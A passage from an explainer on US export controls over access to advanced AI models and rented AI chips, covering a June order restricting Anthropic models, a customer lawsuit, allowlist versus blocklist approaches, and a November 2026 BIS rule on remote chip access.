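Lawyers and analysts also disagree about what the letter covered. Mayer Brown reads it as a control on API access. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is less sure. Its paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* quotes the letter's reference to the "sending or taking of the model out of the United States", which may not include remote use. If it doesn't, Anthropic shut out far more people than it had to. The order took effect on a Friday evening, so the company had little opportunity to find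 out, and a wrong guess could have broken the law.

The department relied partly on a rule about items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' hacking abilities gave the department factual grounds for concern about those services, but finds no precedent for using the rule against foreigners from every country.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued the government over the order on 23 June. Legion is American, but its development team includes Canadians who work from Canada. Its complaint described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to Stanciuc's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws, according to MLex's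 *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026).

The department withdrew the requirement a week later, which left little for a judge to strike down. No ruling in the case is publicly known. The department could therefore try the same approach with another model, and the provider would again have to decide within hours whether to comply.

### Blocking some users or admitting only a few

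Most of the controls described so far admit customers unless something marks them as prohibited. An allowlist instead admits only named, vetted customers. Anthropic used both approaches for the same underlying model, selling Fable 5 widely and limiting Mythos 5 to chosen partners.

OpenAI's organisation verification falls between the two, because any developer in a supported country can apply and OpenAI doesn't have to choose each one in advance.

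| Approach | What happens to an unknown applicant | Honest people it excludes | How a prohibited user could still get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block barred users | Gets in | Those who resemble barred users | Through an account with no visible link to a barred place or owner |
| Admit anyone who passes a check | Gets in after the check | Those without the right documents, or unwilling to share them | With help from someone who can pass |
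| Allowlist | Stays out | Everyone the provider has not chosen | Through an insider or stolen credentials at an admitted organisation |

Relays usually get access by buying new accounts. An allowlist makes this much harder because it admits only a short list of organisations that Anthropic knows. This may be one reason why Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5. The list would be less help against stolen keys like those Storm-2139 used.

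The exemption of 26 June also meant that Anthropic did not have to check the nationality of each employee at an approved organisation. Once the department had approved the organisation, its foreign employees could use Mythos 5 too. The department in effect relied on each partner to know its own staff. That is reasonable for a few organisations that run critical infrastructure, but the government could not individually vet every business that uses Claude.

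Anthropic has not said how many organisations regained access to Mythos 5 that day, describing them as a "set of US organizations". At the end of June it was still negotiating access for other partners, including those abroad. By contrast, it says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

In the earlier example of a hypothetical provider with 10 million accounts, an imperfect check wrongly flagged 99,500 honest accounts and missed 5,000 prohibited ones. An allowlist of 50,000 honest accounts would admit no prohibited users if the vetting were perfect, but it would exclude 9.9 million honest accounts, about 100 times as many as the check. A provider might accept that for a model that can find and exploit flaws in critical software, but it would make little sense for a model that mostly drafts emails.

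Those excluded may include people the provider most wants to help. According to Baran, more than 100 cybersecurity researchers complained that the June ban was obstructing legitimate defensive work. An independent researcher who protects a small hospital's computers, for example, is unlikely to be on any list of trusted partners.

Another AI developer, which Mayer Brown does not name, also announced a limited release on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave its new models first to a "small group of trusted partners" and told the government who they were. It called this a short-term step and expected to offer the models more widely within weeks. A temporary allowlist limits a model's reach less than a permanent one, but it protects the model only until general release.

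### Earlier attempts to control rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. IAPS cites reports that China could gain remote access to the equivalent of 670,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would increase its total supply of advanced AI computing by about 60%.

In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers. This was the closest proposal to a bank's customer check, and it followed a 2021 executive order about foreign hackers using American servers. Cloud companies would have had to ask every customer to find out which ones were foreign, so the rule would have burdened Americans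 too. The Biden administration left office in January 2025 without finalizing the rule.

In September 2025 BIS adopted its own version of OFAC's 50 percent rule. Until then, restrictions on a company on the Entity List did not automatically apply to its subsidiaries. The Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. It would cover a half-owned subsidiary of Zhipu, which is on the list, but not a subsidiary of a Chinese company that BIS has not listed. BIS suspended the rule for one year that November, during a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it.

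BIS has also made customer checks a condition of licensed sales of certain chips to China. Under a rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026, the company receiving the chips must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. The American exporter relies on the recipient's checks, much as a bank in New York relies on the checks of the foreign bank that sends it a payment.

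The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over cloud services. The House has passed its version, H.R. 2683, but the Senate's, S. 3519, was still in committee when IAPS reviewed it after the June order. Like the distillation bills, the act will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

The Senate text covers only the rental of basic computing infrastructure, so a Chinese lab could train a model on a managed service, where the cloud company runs more of the system, without being covered by the law. IAPS wants the Senate to include managed services. The House text appears to also cover finished software used over the internet, which would include Claude and ChatGPT. That would give BIS a much stronger legal basis for an order like the one in June. IAPS sees this as a chance for Congress to set limits on that power, so that the government does not have to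 rely on broad readings of laws meant for other things.

Legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency may already have, so the bill does not prove Mayer Brown's point that BIS lacks this authority now.

### The rule of 19 November

BIS issued a new rule on advanced chips without waiting for Congress to act. Since 19 November 2026, sellers have needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer these chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China and Iran.

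"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s. The 670,000 chips in IAPS's estimate would be almost 900 times the threshold.

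An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work among several of its own buildings, because the rule adds together data centres that are linked to work as one. The rule also applies if an operator buys chips for permitted customers and later uses them for a Chinese company.

The rule legally controls the chips, not the act of renting them, so BIS has less power over an operator that already has all the chips it needs than over one that plans to buy more. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, but Wiley notes that it narrows BIS's earlier position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. Data centres that were already serving the restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

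The rule requires chip exporters and data centres to find out who their customers are through "robust due diligence", which includes checking for direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). An exporter can't protect itself by not asking, because the export regulations count awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge. This resembles the "reason to know" standard in Epsilon's case.

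The table compares the November rule with the June order, as Anthropic described it, and with Anthropic's usual terms. The entries for the November rule apply when the employer or company rents enough computing power to pass the threshold.

| Customer | June order on Fable 5 | Anthropic's usual terms | November rule on chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian citizen working for an American firm in San Jose | Barred without a licence | Allowed | Not covered |
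| Chinese citizen working for a German firm in Berlin | Barred without a licence | Allowed | Not covered |
| American citizen working for an American firm in Moscow | Allowed | Barred | Not covered |
| Singapore subsidiary wholly owned by a Chinese company | Barred without a licence | Barred | Licence needed |

The November rule is easier to apply than the June order because it concerns a small number of large customers. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, 760 H100s would cost about $13 million a year to rent. A data centre operator can afford to have lawyers trace the ownership of a customer paying that much, but a chatbot provider can't do that for someone on a free plan. The operator also sees directly how many chips each customer uses. A customer may still deceive the operator by secretly renting the chips for somebody else, which is the problem banks have with nested accounts.

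The rule governs computing power, not ordinary model subscriptions. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as controlling access to advanced chips and servers. A programmer in Shanghai who uses Claude receives answers but cannot use the chips to train a model, so Anthropic's own terms remain the main barrier to such use. The rule also formally removes the export classification for model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025.

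### Early objections

BIS issued the rule without asking for public comments beforehand, a procedure that agencies often reserve for emergencies. It is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. The law firm Morrison Foerster expects companies to question the threshold and the method of adding data centres together. It also describes as "contestable" some of BIS's statements about the legality of data centres that served Chinese companies before the rule existed. The opinions BIS had published since 2009 gave those operators reason to think that renting out chips was allowed.

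The rule may also burden companies that have nothing to do with China. It adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that some buyers will divert them. Buyers with American headquarters can qualify for an exemption, but a Brazilian university or a Malaysian bank that wants its own chips may have to wait for a licence.

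The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI. This early estimate covers little more than two weeks, and some of the delayed deals may go ahead once operators have licences. SemiAnalysis also expects Chinese labs to train more of their models at home and use data centres abroad mainly to run them. It estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have already reached China, where customer checks at foreign data centres cannot affect who uses them.
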